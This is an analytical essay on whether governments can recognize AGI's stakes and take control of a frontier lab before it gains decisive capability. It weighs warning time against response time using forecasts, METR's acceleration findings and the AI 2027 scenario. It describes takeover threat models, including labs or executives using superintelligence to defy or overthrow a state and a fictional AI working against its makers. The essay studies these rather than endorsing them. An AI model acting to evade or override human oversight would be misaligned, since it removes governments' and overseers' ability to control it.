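# Whether governments can recognize AGI's stakes before a private lab reaches AGI

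## The forecast of a government takeover and the objection that it would come too late

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. The companies trying to build it include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are known as frontier labs because they train the world's most capable AI models. None belongs to a government. The atomic bomb came out of a government project, and some forecasters think AGI will end up in one too. They expect officials to eventually recognize the stakes and carry out a state takeover, in which the government gains the final say over how a lab builds and uses its strongest models.

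People who raise the timing objection accept that a government would want to take over, but doubt that it would act soon enough. Officials have to learn what a lab has built, come to believe that it matters, agree on a response and carry it out. By then the lab may have AI so powerful that no government could force the lab to comply.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known forecast of a takeover is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily.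 Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would follow by 2030. He presented this mainly as a prediction, though much of the chapter argues that it should happen.

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would bring new weapons and probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so a lead of a few months could decide a conflict. He also argues that startups cannot protect such a technology from Chinese espionage, and that this alone is nearly enough to force the government to intervene. In his view, officials also would not tolerate a chief executive who commanded the equivalent of a private nuclear arsenal. He thinks a takeover is the only plausible response once people in Washington see AI in these terms, so its date depends on when they do.

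Aschenbrenner expected the realization to come "slowly at first, then all at once", as it had with Covid and the atomic bomb. In late February 2020 almost nobody in American public life was treating Covid as an emergency. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. Recognition of the atomic bomb's potential took longer. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the possibility well before most of his colleagues, who mocked his appeals for secrecy, and opinion changed only as experimental results came in. Aschenbrenner expected each new generation of AI models to change opinion in the same way. A frightening demonstration might speed this up, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself.

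The government also acted late in both precedents, as Aschenbrenner admits, and he predicts that it will be "incredibly late and hamfisted" with AGI. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed a committee, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. Szilard believed that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. But no private company was about to finish the job first in either case. A late response to a pandemic still saves lives, and the late start on the bomb still produced one, but a late response to a lab that can already defy the government might achieve nothing. The precedents therefore support the forecast less than they seem to.

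Aschenbrenner leaves open when a government takeover would begin. He calls it a matter of "not if but when" and hopes for an early start, because officials would need a couple of years to secure the labs and build a working merged organization. He says much less about a takeover that starts too late to succeed, though his chapter gives a reason one might. If private labs develop superintelligence, he writes, a chief executive could plausibly stage a coup against the US government without the staff's cooperation, since AI would by then be doing most of their work. He also writes that if a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, federal authorities would of course step in. These claims are consistent only if the government could still take control from someone able to overthrow it.

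Another objection to Aschenbrenner's forecast is that the government may not have enough reason to take over the labs. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post that appeared the month after his essays, accepts his premises about AI progress but denies that a takeover follows from them. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments buy all of these on the market and guard only a few secret steps at the end of weapons production. If AGI turns out to be a general input of that kind, the state can keep its own applications secret and leave the labs alone. One commenter replied that the huge cluster of chips needed to train AGI is a choke point, much as uranium enrichment is for the bomb, and that this gives the state a reason to get closely involved. The timing objection is separate, and would stand even if the government's motive were as strong as Aschenbrenner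 believes.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the timing objection has five premises:

1. AGI may come within a few years.
2. Governments form a consensus, legislate and build institutions slowly.
3. A lab can hold decisive capability before a government has finished. (Decisive capability is AI strong enough that whoever holds it could override the opposition of others, including a government.)
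4. The lab would not hand over control unasked.
5. Once the lab holds decisive capability, the government can no longer take control.

No single text sets out all five premises. The most compact statement of the core is a comment under *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, whose writer suggests that when the first AI alarming enough to rouse a government appears, it may already be too late to take control. The commenter's reason is that the necessary code, models and computing power might by then be in so many hands that shutting down the first developer would gain officials only a year. This differs from premise 5 as stated above, because a government in that position could take control of the lab and still fail to control AGI.

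A more recent version comes from the AI safety community as practical advice. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development down. Jurkovic concludes that in many scenarios, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or sharp slowdown within six to twelve months. The post recommends seeking one from the labs, "without government involvement", or from the state of California. It recommends lobbying Washington only after a major incident, roughly ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. Jurkovic's earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), instead described a scenario in which the government realizes that AI will be decisive for national power and locks down the labs in late 2026, a year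 before AGI.

### Warning time against response time

The objection depends mainly on two lengths of time. Warning time runs from the first evidence a government could act on until a lab has decisive capability. Response time runs from the same evidence until the government has effective control. A takeover comes in time only if response time is shorter than warning time.

A government's response time includes the time officials take to reach recognition, decide what to do, and do it, and they can fail at any of these stages. Recognition is the point at which those with the power to act believe that AGI is near and important enough to act on. Intelligence scholars have long studied the gap between warning and response, the subject of George and Holl's (1997) *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. The CIA's 2025 review of *Contemporary Intelligence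 Warning Cases* describes two kinds of failure. In Type A, an intelligence service does not detect a threat and communicate it, and in Type B, policymakers receive the warning and do not act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* applies much the same division to AI. It focuses mainly on failures of detection, in which AI systems might cross strategically significant thresholds before anyone with authority recognizes it.

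Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government needs nine months to respond: five to recognize what is happening, one to decide and three to carry out the decision. With six months of warning, it finishes three months after the lab reaches AGI. With eighteen months, it finishes nine months before the lab does. If officials had prepared and needed only one month for recognition, the response would take five months, and they would finish a month early even with six months of warning. The objection holds only if the response would take longer than the warning period, so supporting it requires estimating and comparing both, not just showing that AGI is close or that governments are slow.

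They also depend on each other, because evidence that would quickly convince a skeptical official tends to come from a very capable system, and such a system leaves less time. The commenter who worried about the late wake-up call distinguished AI that can carry out long tasks and do many ordinary jobs, which would alarm governments, from AI that can do AI research itself, after which progress might accelerate out of control. Governments would have to act in the interval between the two. In the commenter's hopeful case, a system that could barely manage routine jobs would cost $100 billion to train and one that could do research would need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, so governments would have years to bring the world's large data centers under control. Another commenter found such an interval hard to imagine, since an AI able to work through long tasks would probably be able to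 do research too. The hopeful case looks weaker now than in 2024. Jurkovic expects AI to automate and accelerate much of AI research during 2027.

### AGI and decisive capability

The objection that a government takeover would come too late requires a lab to have turned AGI into decisive capability, not just built it, before the government acts. A lab could have a system that matches skilled people at nearly every kind of desk work and still be unable to resist a court order or a power cut. To gain decisive capability, it would need enough computing power to run the system at great scale, and time to use it for hacking, weapons or building a much more capable successor. This could take years, or it could happen quickly. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* defines AGI as a system able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, but holds that the definition hardly matters because every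 milestone will follow soon after AI automates AI research. It still predicts that the government will step in around the time of AGI and very likely before superintelligence, which assumes that the government will have enough time to act.

The deadline for a government takeover could also fall before AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much, and that this might come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI. Kokotajlo was writing about career planning, but the reasoning also applies to governments. If an army or an economy depended so heavily on one lab that no official dared to confront it, the government would have lost its chance to take over the lab, even if the lab's models were still well short of AGI.

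### Ownership, control and the grades of control

Nationalization, in which the state takes ownership, is the strongest form of government takeover. Unfortunately, much of the public argument is about nationalization, even though ownership and control don't always go together. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June 2026 that President Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies. A minority stake would give the government a share of the profits and perhaps some votes, but it would not by itself allow any official to stop a training run. A government could also gain control without ownership. Aschenbrenner did not expect literal nationalization, but he thought the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might come to resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which have private shareholders and do military work for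 the state. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) treats the real issues as who holds the models, who can access them, who authorizes their release and who has the final say. It places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum.

That continuum has four main grades. The lowest is visibility, in which officials know what a lab is training and what its models can do because the lab reports to them or lets them test models before release. According to the Cairo Review, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary version of this, with 30 days of early access. Visibility gives a government no control over the lab, but officials get the first usable evidence sooner and so have more warning.

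The next power is the power to block release. The US government exercised something like it in June 2026, when it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, although the Cairo Review found no settled answer about who had the authority to decide. This power can work fast because it requires little more than an order and a company that obeys. But it doesn't cover internal deployment, which is a lab's use of a model inside the company before or without a public release. A lab that used its best model for AI research could approach decisive capability without selling the model to anyone.

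Supervision of internal work would close that gap by giving officials a say over what the lab trains, what it uses its models for and how it guards them. The government would need people who understand the work and can be present while it goes on, and it cannot recruit them by decree. Supervision is the lowest grade that can amount to a state takeover, and only if the officials make the final decisions.

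The fullest form of government takeover is a project that the state runs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government that brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and notes that even this would not require literal nationalization. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the government could nationalize the developers, start its own project or form a public-private partnership. Whichever it chose, it would probably also have to absorb friendly projects and block hostile ones, and this extra work would slow its response.

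Each grade has a different response time. A government able to block a release within days might need years to set up a project. Anyone who predicts that the government will take control in time should say which grade they mean, since the prediction may be almost certainly right for one grade and almost certainly wrong for another. Action at one grade can also speed up or buy time for others. Better visibility into the labs now helps a government recognize the stakes sooner, and an early order that slows a lab down leaves more time for slower measures. Soft nationalization, a step-by-step growth of government control over labs that remain in private hands, therefore matters to the timing question even if each step is small. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States was not close to formal nationalization and that soft nationalization was already under way. It expects China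 to rely on "state steering", because Beijing can already direct companies through party channels, security reviews and registration rules. China may therefore need less time to reach the middle grades, at some risk of driving away the engineers who make its labs worth controlling.

### Which premises the objection cannot do without

The nearness of AGI and the slowness of governments (premises 1 and 2) support the objection, but it could still hold if either were false. If AGI were twenty years away but arrived in one sudden leap, governments would still have little warning. Slow legislatures are a problem only if a takeover needs new laws, so a government that could act under existing laws might respond quickly.

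The objection fails if any one of the other three premises is false. Premise 3, that a lab can reach AGI first, restates the comparison between warning time and response time. If premise 4 is false and labs invite the government in, most of the response time disappears, because officials would have the evidence and no opposition to overcome.

Premise 5 looks trivially true, because decisive capability is by definition enough to override a government, so a government could not take control from a lab that had it and was willing to use it. The question is whether a company could ever reach that position while its data centers stand on the state's territory and its staff live within reach of the police. In a short 2024 post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), Seth Herd argues that it could not. Governments hold a monopoly on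 force, he writes, and do not need to build AGI to control it, since a few armed agents could arrive at the company and announce that the government wants a part in every consequential decision. Herd thinks politicians may well miss the implications of AGI until late, but that the people who work in national security will not.

If Herd is right about force, the government never runs out of time to act, and even a very slow one eventually gets control. The objection would then fail whatever the two speeds are. A late takeover could still go badly, though that is a less serious problem than a takeover being impossible. Aschenbrenner expects that a government stepping in at the last moment would find the secrets and the models already stolen, and Jurkovic warned in 2024 that nationalization after AGI could bring confusion and bad decisions inside the project.

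## How soon a private lab could reach AGI, and how much warning there would be

Forecasts of AGI published in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives the earliest date. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, as Digg reported. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can. Demis Hassabis, who runs the same lab, expects AGI within two to three years, according to an October report in the Free Press Journal. His definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

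On November 13, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, but still saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May gave later dates for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts) said 2047.

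The same forecasters can give dates decades apart depending on how the milestone is defined. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that work like their own would be automated by 2060, but did not give even odds for all labor until the 2100s. A milestone that covers every occupation cannot be reached until the hardest one is automated. Definitions do not explain the widest gap in the 2026 forecasts, since Patel's milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's and his date is about twenty years earlier. Part of that gap may exist because the panel answered before the summer and autumn of 2026, but most of it is probably a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research itself.

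The first premise of the timing objection, that AGI may come within a few years, therefore looks plausible but far from certain. A government could accept the premise and still not know how long it had to act.

### How faster research shortens the warning

Warning time shrinks if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A lab trains a model and, before selling it, uses it to write code and run experiments for its own researchers. They finish the next model sooner, that model helps them more, and the one after it arrives sooner still, while the government's procedures get no faster.

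Suppose that getting from the first alarming model, whenever it appears, to decisive capability would take 24 months of research at the old pace. At double speed, it would take 12 months. If the speed doubled again halfway through the work, the first half would take six months and the second three, for a total of nine. At ten times the old pace, all the work would take less than three months.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a lab would need AI to increase its research labor roughly tenfold to double its pace of progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on algorithms that make better use of that power. If each used to supply half of the growth in capability, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall growth to double. Cotra allows for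 a range of two to three times. Algorithmic progress in turn takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the form economists call Cobb-Douglas, output rises with the square root of labor, so the lab needs four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first, which increases the labor required over time. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

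The same arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt that progress would keep accelerating. Under the equal-shares assumption, quadrupling the original pace would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast, and therefore about 49 times the labor. That is more than five times what the first doubling took, even without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Better models might supply that labor, since a lab can run many copies and each new generation does more of the work unaided. If they can't, progress settles at a faster rate but stops accelerating. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, the speed-up compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year.

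Work other than coding could also hold research back. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, and METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that if people spend half their time on non-coding work that AI cannot do, even instant coding would at most double their output.

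### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test so far of whether this loop has begun. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

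The published evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic's scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show how quickly AI is improving at vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction or running a large project.

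Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organizations had that evidence and were still quite uncertain how to interpret it.

The recent speed-up in AI progress may have a cause other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models, which labs train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. The pseudonymous *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's and that Anthropic had none until late 2025. On this view, each lab doubled its pace once, when it scaled up reinforcement learning, and AI assistance need not explain either doubling. *dprkay's Shortform*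 (2026) redraws METR's graph as a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Both readings fit the public data reasonably well, and both imply more warning than Cotra's extrapolation, because a one-time jump does not compound.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety rules, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version of the same report, which called it plausible that the speed-up did exceed a factor of two. METR calculated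 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

In its share sale filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it might imminently meet the acceleration threshold. It amended the filing on November 10 to say that it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and a company about to sell shares has reasons to disclose risks early. The announcement also does not show how far Anthropic is from decisive capability. Still, the people with the best view of the research expect it to keep accelerating.

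### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the data show loss falling four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

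OpenAI's models are not necessarily becoming more capable seven times as fast, because loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in the loss data. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer output to work toward an answer, so benchmark scores and loss can change independently.

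The ratio is also large because the starting pace was so slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining despite being almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once. Mowshowitz also mentions the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, though he doubts it himself. When Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, METR saw a less clear speed-up in that curve too.

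If gw is right, the loss data provide little evidence that AI is accelerating its own development. They do show how abruptly a lab can move and how late the public can find out. The break came in February, and OpenAI published the numbers nine months later, in late November. Outsiders may not be able to rely on tests to find out sooner, since METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to track.

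### AI 2027 as a dated example

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that goes from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months. By March 2027, OpenBrain has AI that outperforms the best human programmers. Around September, it has AI that outperforms its best researchers, and in December, about three months later, it has superintelligence.

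In the fictional scenario, the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team in February, after Chinese spies steal one of the company's models. In October, a leaked memo reveals that the newest AI may be working against its makers, and after a public outcry the government puts officials on a joint oversight committee with the company's leaders. This happens seven months after AI automates coding and two months before superintelligence. The scenario has two endings, depending on whether the committee slows the work.

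The government acts in time, in the sense that its representatives take part in the decision while it still matters, because a memo leaks. If the memo had reached the press ten weeks later, the committee would have met after the company had superintelligence. The officials also gain a share in supervising one company's work, which is much less than a government project, and they have only nine months, which leaves little time to do more.

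In December 2025 the same forecasters published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than their April model had, mainly because they had become less confident that AI would speed up research much before then. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) presents a simplified version. METR's work at Anthropic bears directly on the doubts about research speedup that led to the later dates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts METR's result several months ahead of the original scenario, and Cotra thinks that, taken naively, the result implies much shorter timelines than the scenario's forecasters had projected.

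The fictional government would have more time between automated coding and superintelligence only if AI improved more slowly during that period. Moving the whole story three years later would not lengthen it.

### The case for a long warning

Replying to Aschenbrenner in August 2024, Kannegieter argued for slower progress and named several obstacles to AGI by 2027. He argued that language models could not reason about situations unlike those in their training data. High-quality public text might run out by about 2028, and much expert knowledge was never written down. Models also made things up, and a research assistant that builds on its own fabrications soon becomes useless. Aschenbrenner hoped that tools and longer chains of thought would "unhobble" the models, but Kannegieter thought this assumed the understanding they lacked.

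The claim about reasoning looks much weaker now than it did in July 2024, when Kannegieter cited abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. In December 2026, Techkoll reported OpenAI's announcement that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a result it could not have copied from its training text. Limits on data have not stopped progress either. Reinforcement learning lets a model improve by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check, and the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows how much a lab can gain without improving a model's ability to predict text. That also counts against his doubts about unhobbling. OpenAI's loss curve suggests that pretraining itself has become more productive.

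Unreliability has been the most persistent obstacle to AGI. In a March 2026 study in METR's collected *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test. Errors matter most in long tasks, where one mistake can spoil everything that follows. But models are quickly getting better at long tasks. *METR Time Horizons* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. It describes an update in which the length of task AI can handle was doubling about every three and a half months for recent models, compared with every seven months in METR's original estimate.

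Even if AI can do the research, computing power may limit how fast it goes. Researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments need chips, which a lab can't get by adding more AI workers. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the speed-up will compound. METR saw no bottleneck likely to limit progress within a year, but as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Labs can also use AI to find experiments that need less computing power, and nobody outside the labs knows how much that will help.

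Slow adoption of AI would give governments more warning only if a lab needed the outside economy, for example to build chips or weapons, before it could defy a government. The argument for slow adoption is that companies must reorganize, regulators must approve, and factories take years to build, so even very capable AI might take a decade to transform an economy or an army. But this would not hold back a lab's use of its own models. If hospitals and banks took ten years to adopt AI while the lab automated its research in one, officials would see few signs of change in the economy when they most needed warning. Adoption is also moving fast. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold in early 2026.

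The speed-up surprised even the people best placed to foresee it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Officials follow the field less closely, so it would be optimistic to assume they will foresee the next one.

### Three warning times

By November 2026, METR's assessment had given governments public evidence they could act on, so the warning period had begun by then. How long it lasts depends on assumptions that nobody can yet settle.

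A short warning would last about nine months and end around August 2027. For warning to be this short, the speed-up must compound, as in Cotra's naive extrapolation, and AI must supply most of the labor for each further acceleration. Computing power must not seriously limit experiments, and the lab must be able to turn AGI into decisive capability within weeks or months, mostly with data centers it already has. The public evidence does not establish any of these conditions, but it does not rule them out either, particularly since METR's strongest evidence is secret.

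A medium warning would be about three years, ending in late 2029. In this scenario, research stays at roughly double its old pace or accelerates modestly, because experiments and harder problems take up much of the extra labor. A lab reaches AGI around 2028, as Legg and Hassabis expect, and needs another year or more to gain enough computing power and influence to resist a state. This scenario fits the public data best. The pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, and the capability indexes do not yet show a second break in 2026.

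A long warning would be ten years or more. Governments would have that long only if the recent speed-up is mostly a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, or a real gain from AI assistance that soon reaches a hard limit. AI would still excel at problems with checkable answers but remain unreliable at open-ended work, and a lab would need new factories, robots or wide adoption before its models gave it decisive capability. The median forecasts from Erdil and the Forecasting Research Institute would both allow this much time. A long warning was the natural assumption in 2024, when Kannegieter wrote, but it is harder to defend now.

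If a government dismisses METR's assessment and waits a year for more vivid evidence, a short warning period will have ended before the government starts to act.

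## What it means for a government to recognize AGI's stakes

A report such as METR's can be public for months before anyone in power believes it. Whether a government counts as recognizing AGI's stakes depends on how much of the government has to believe that AGI is near and important, and on exactly what they have to believe. Many arguments about whether governments have recognized the stakes are disagreements about one of these two criteria.

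### From one official's belief to a government's

A belief about AGI can spread through a government in five steps:

1. Awareness: some officials hold the belief.
2. Public statement: leaders say it openly.
3. Official assessment: a body whose job is to judge such things, such as an intelligence agency, adopts it in a formal document.
4. Agreement: the main agencies and Congress broadly share it.
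5. Commitment: the government provides money, staff and legal authority to act on it.

Governments don't have to take these steps in order. A president can announce something that no agency has assessed, and an intelligence service can write an assessment that Congress ignores. One department may already be hiring people to deal with a problem that another considers unrealistic.

The best evidence of awareness in the United States comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the survey ran from late April to mid-July 2026 and had 111 respondents. Nearly half serve or have served in the Defense Department, according to DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026).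 Most expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after, according to Tkeshelashvili's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept.

The respondents do not represent the government, and some have left it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also supported the survey. Still, the answers strongly suggest that some people in national security have noticed AGI. The foreword, by a retired Air Force general and the think tank's chief executive, describes a gap between what these people have concluded and what their institutions have done about it, which in the terms used here means widespread awareness without commitment.

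Agreement and commitment matter most for the timing objection's second premise, that governments act slowly. Awareness alone doesn't let an official order a lab to hand anything over. The hypothetical government described earlier needs nine months to respond, including five for recognition. If its first officials become aware after one month, an observer who hears them talk about AGI and assumes recognition is complete will expect the government to have control in four more months, but it will need eight.

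Commitment overlaps with the decision that follows recognition, since a government has to decide to spend money or grant authority. It belongs on the list because it is the step outsiders can most easily check. An official can talk about AGI with almost no effort, but a testing laboratory needs a budget and staff.

How much agreement is needed also depends on the measure. A president and one department may be able to block a model's release while most of Congress is still doubtful. A state-run AGI project would need large appropriations, which Congress must approve. So a government has recognized AGI's stakes, for a particular measure, once everyone whose consent that measure requires shares the belief.

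### Three beliefs about AGI

Officials who say they take AGI seriously may mean that AI matters for the economy and defense, that AGI is near, or that a single lab could gain decisive capability. A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others.

The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 expresses an official belief that AI matters, which goes well beyond mere awareness. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes its description of AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century" and describes passages on AI in combat and on China as the strongest competitor. But Defense One's account includes no judgment about when AGI might arrive or what a company could do with it. In the assessment, AI mainly makes other threats worse, such as those from China, Russia and terrorist groups. An American lab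 would not fit easily in a document about threats from abroad, so the government's best-known procedure for assessing threats may be focused on the wrong places.

People can believe AGI is important without believing it is near. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that AGI will matter a great deal when it comes, but he argues in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein, a journalist, is too certain it is imminent. At a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026), experts and two members of Congress broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could threaten national security, though they were uncertain about timelines and disputed the concept of AGI itself.

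The belief that a lab could gain decisive capability is rarer in official settings. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, comes close to it in his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*. He distinguishes the race with China for economic and military supremacy from a race toward AGI, which sets humanity against its own creations, and warns against confusing the two. He raises nationalization only for the case where AGI development threatens the constitutional order or concentrates power beyond the reach of checks and balances. He also says that many people in Washington are unaware that AGI could arrive soon, or discount the possibility.

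A government has a reason to take over a lab only once officials think the company could soon refuse them and get away with it. If they think AI matters, they have reasons to buy models, support chip factories and restrict exports to China. If they also think AGI is near, they have reasons to hurry and to prepare for job losses. But neither belief gives them a reason to want the final say over a company that already sells them what they need, especially since a takeover might slow the company down.

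A government worried about China stealing a lab's models could address that problem with guards, security clearances and strict rules instead of moving into the lab, so Aschenbrenner's argument about espionage is a weak counterexample. Defense contractors work under all three measures while their own executives run the business. Fear that AI will escape everyone's control, which is behind the survey's most widely reported results, is a stronger counterexample. But it gives officials a reason to stop dangerous work, which they could do with a ban or a pause, without running the lab themselves.

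### What Buchanan's government knew

In March 2025, Klein published *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan believed transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade and had been trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take the possibility seriously.

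Klein asked why, if perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, nearly everything the administration had asked of the labs was voluntary. Buchanan answered that a person can look at the trend and conclude that AGI is coming soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028, and that officials should understand what a policy will do before they adopt it. He said his team had restricted chip exports because this would be useful whatever happened next, and had created the AI Safety Institute to give the next administration something to build on.

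After a reader shared the interview on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that the government plainly did not know. The commenter argued that the labs were openly promising to upend the balance of power, so a government that understood them would be rushing to nationalize or ban them. The commenter was skeptical of the labs' promises, but thought that even a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2028 called for immediate action.

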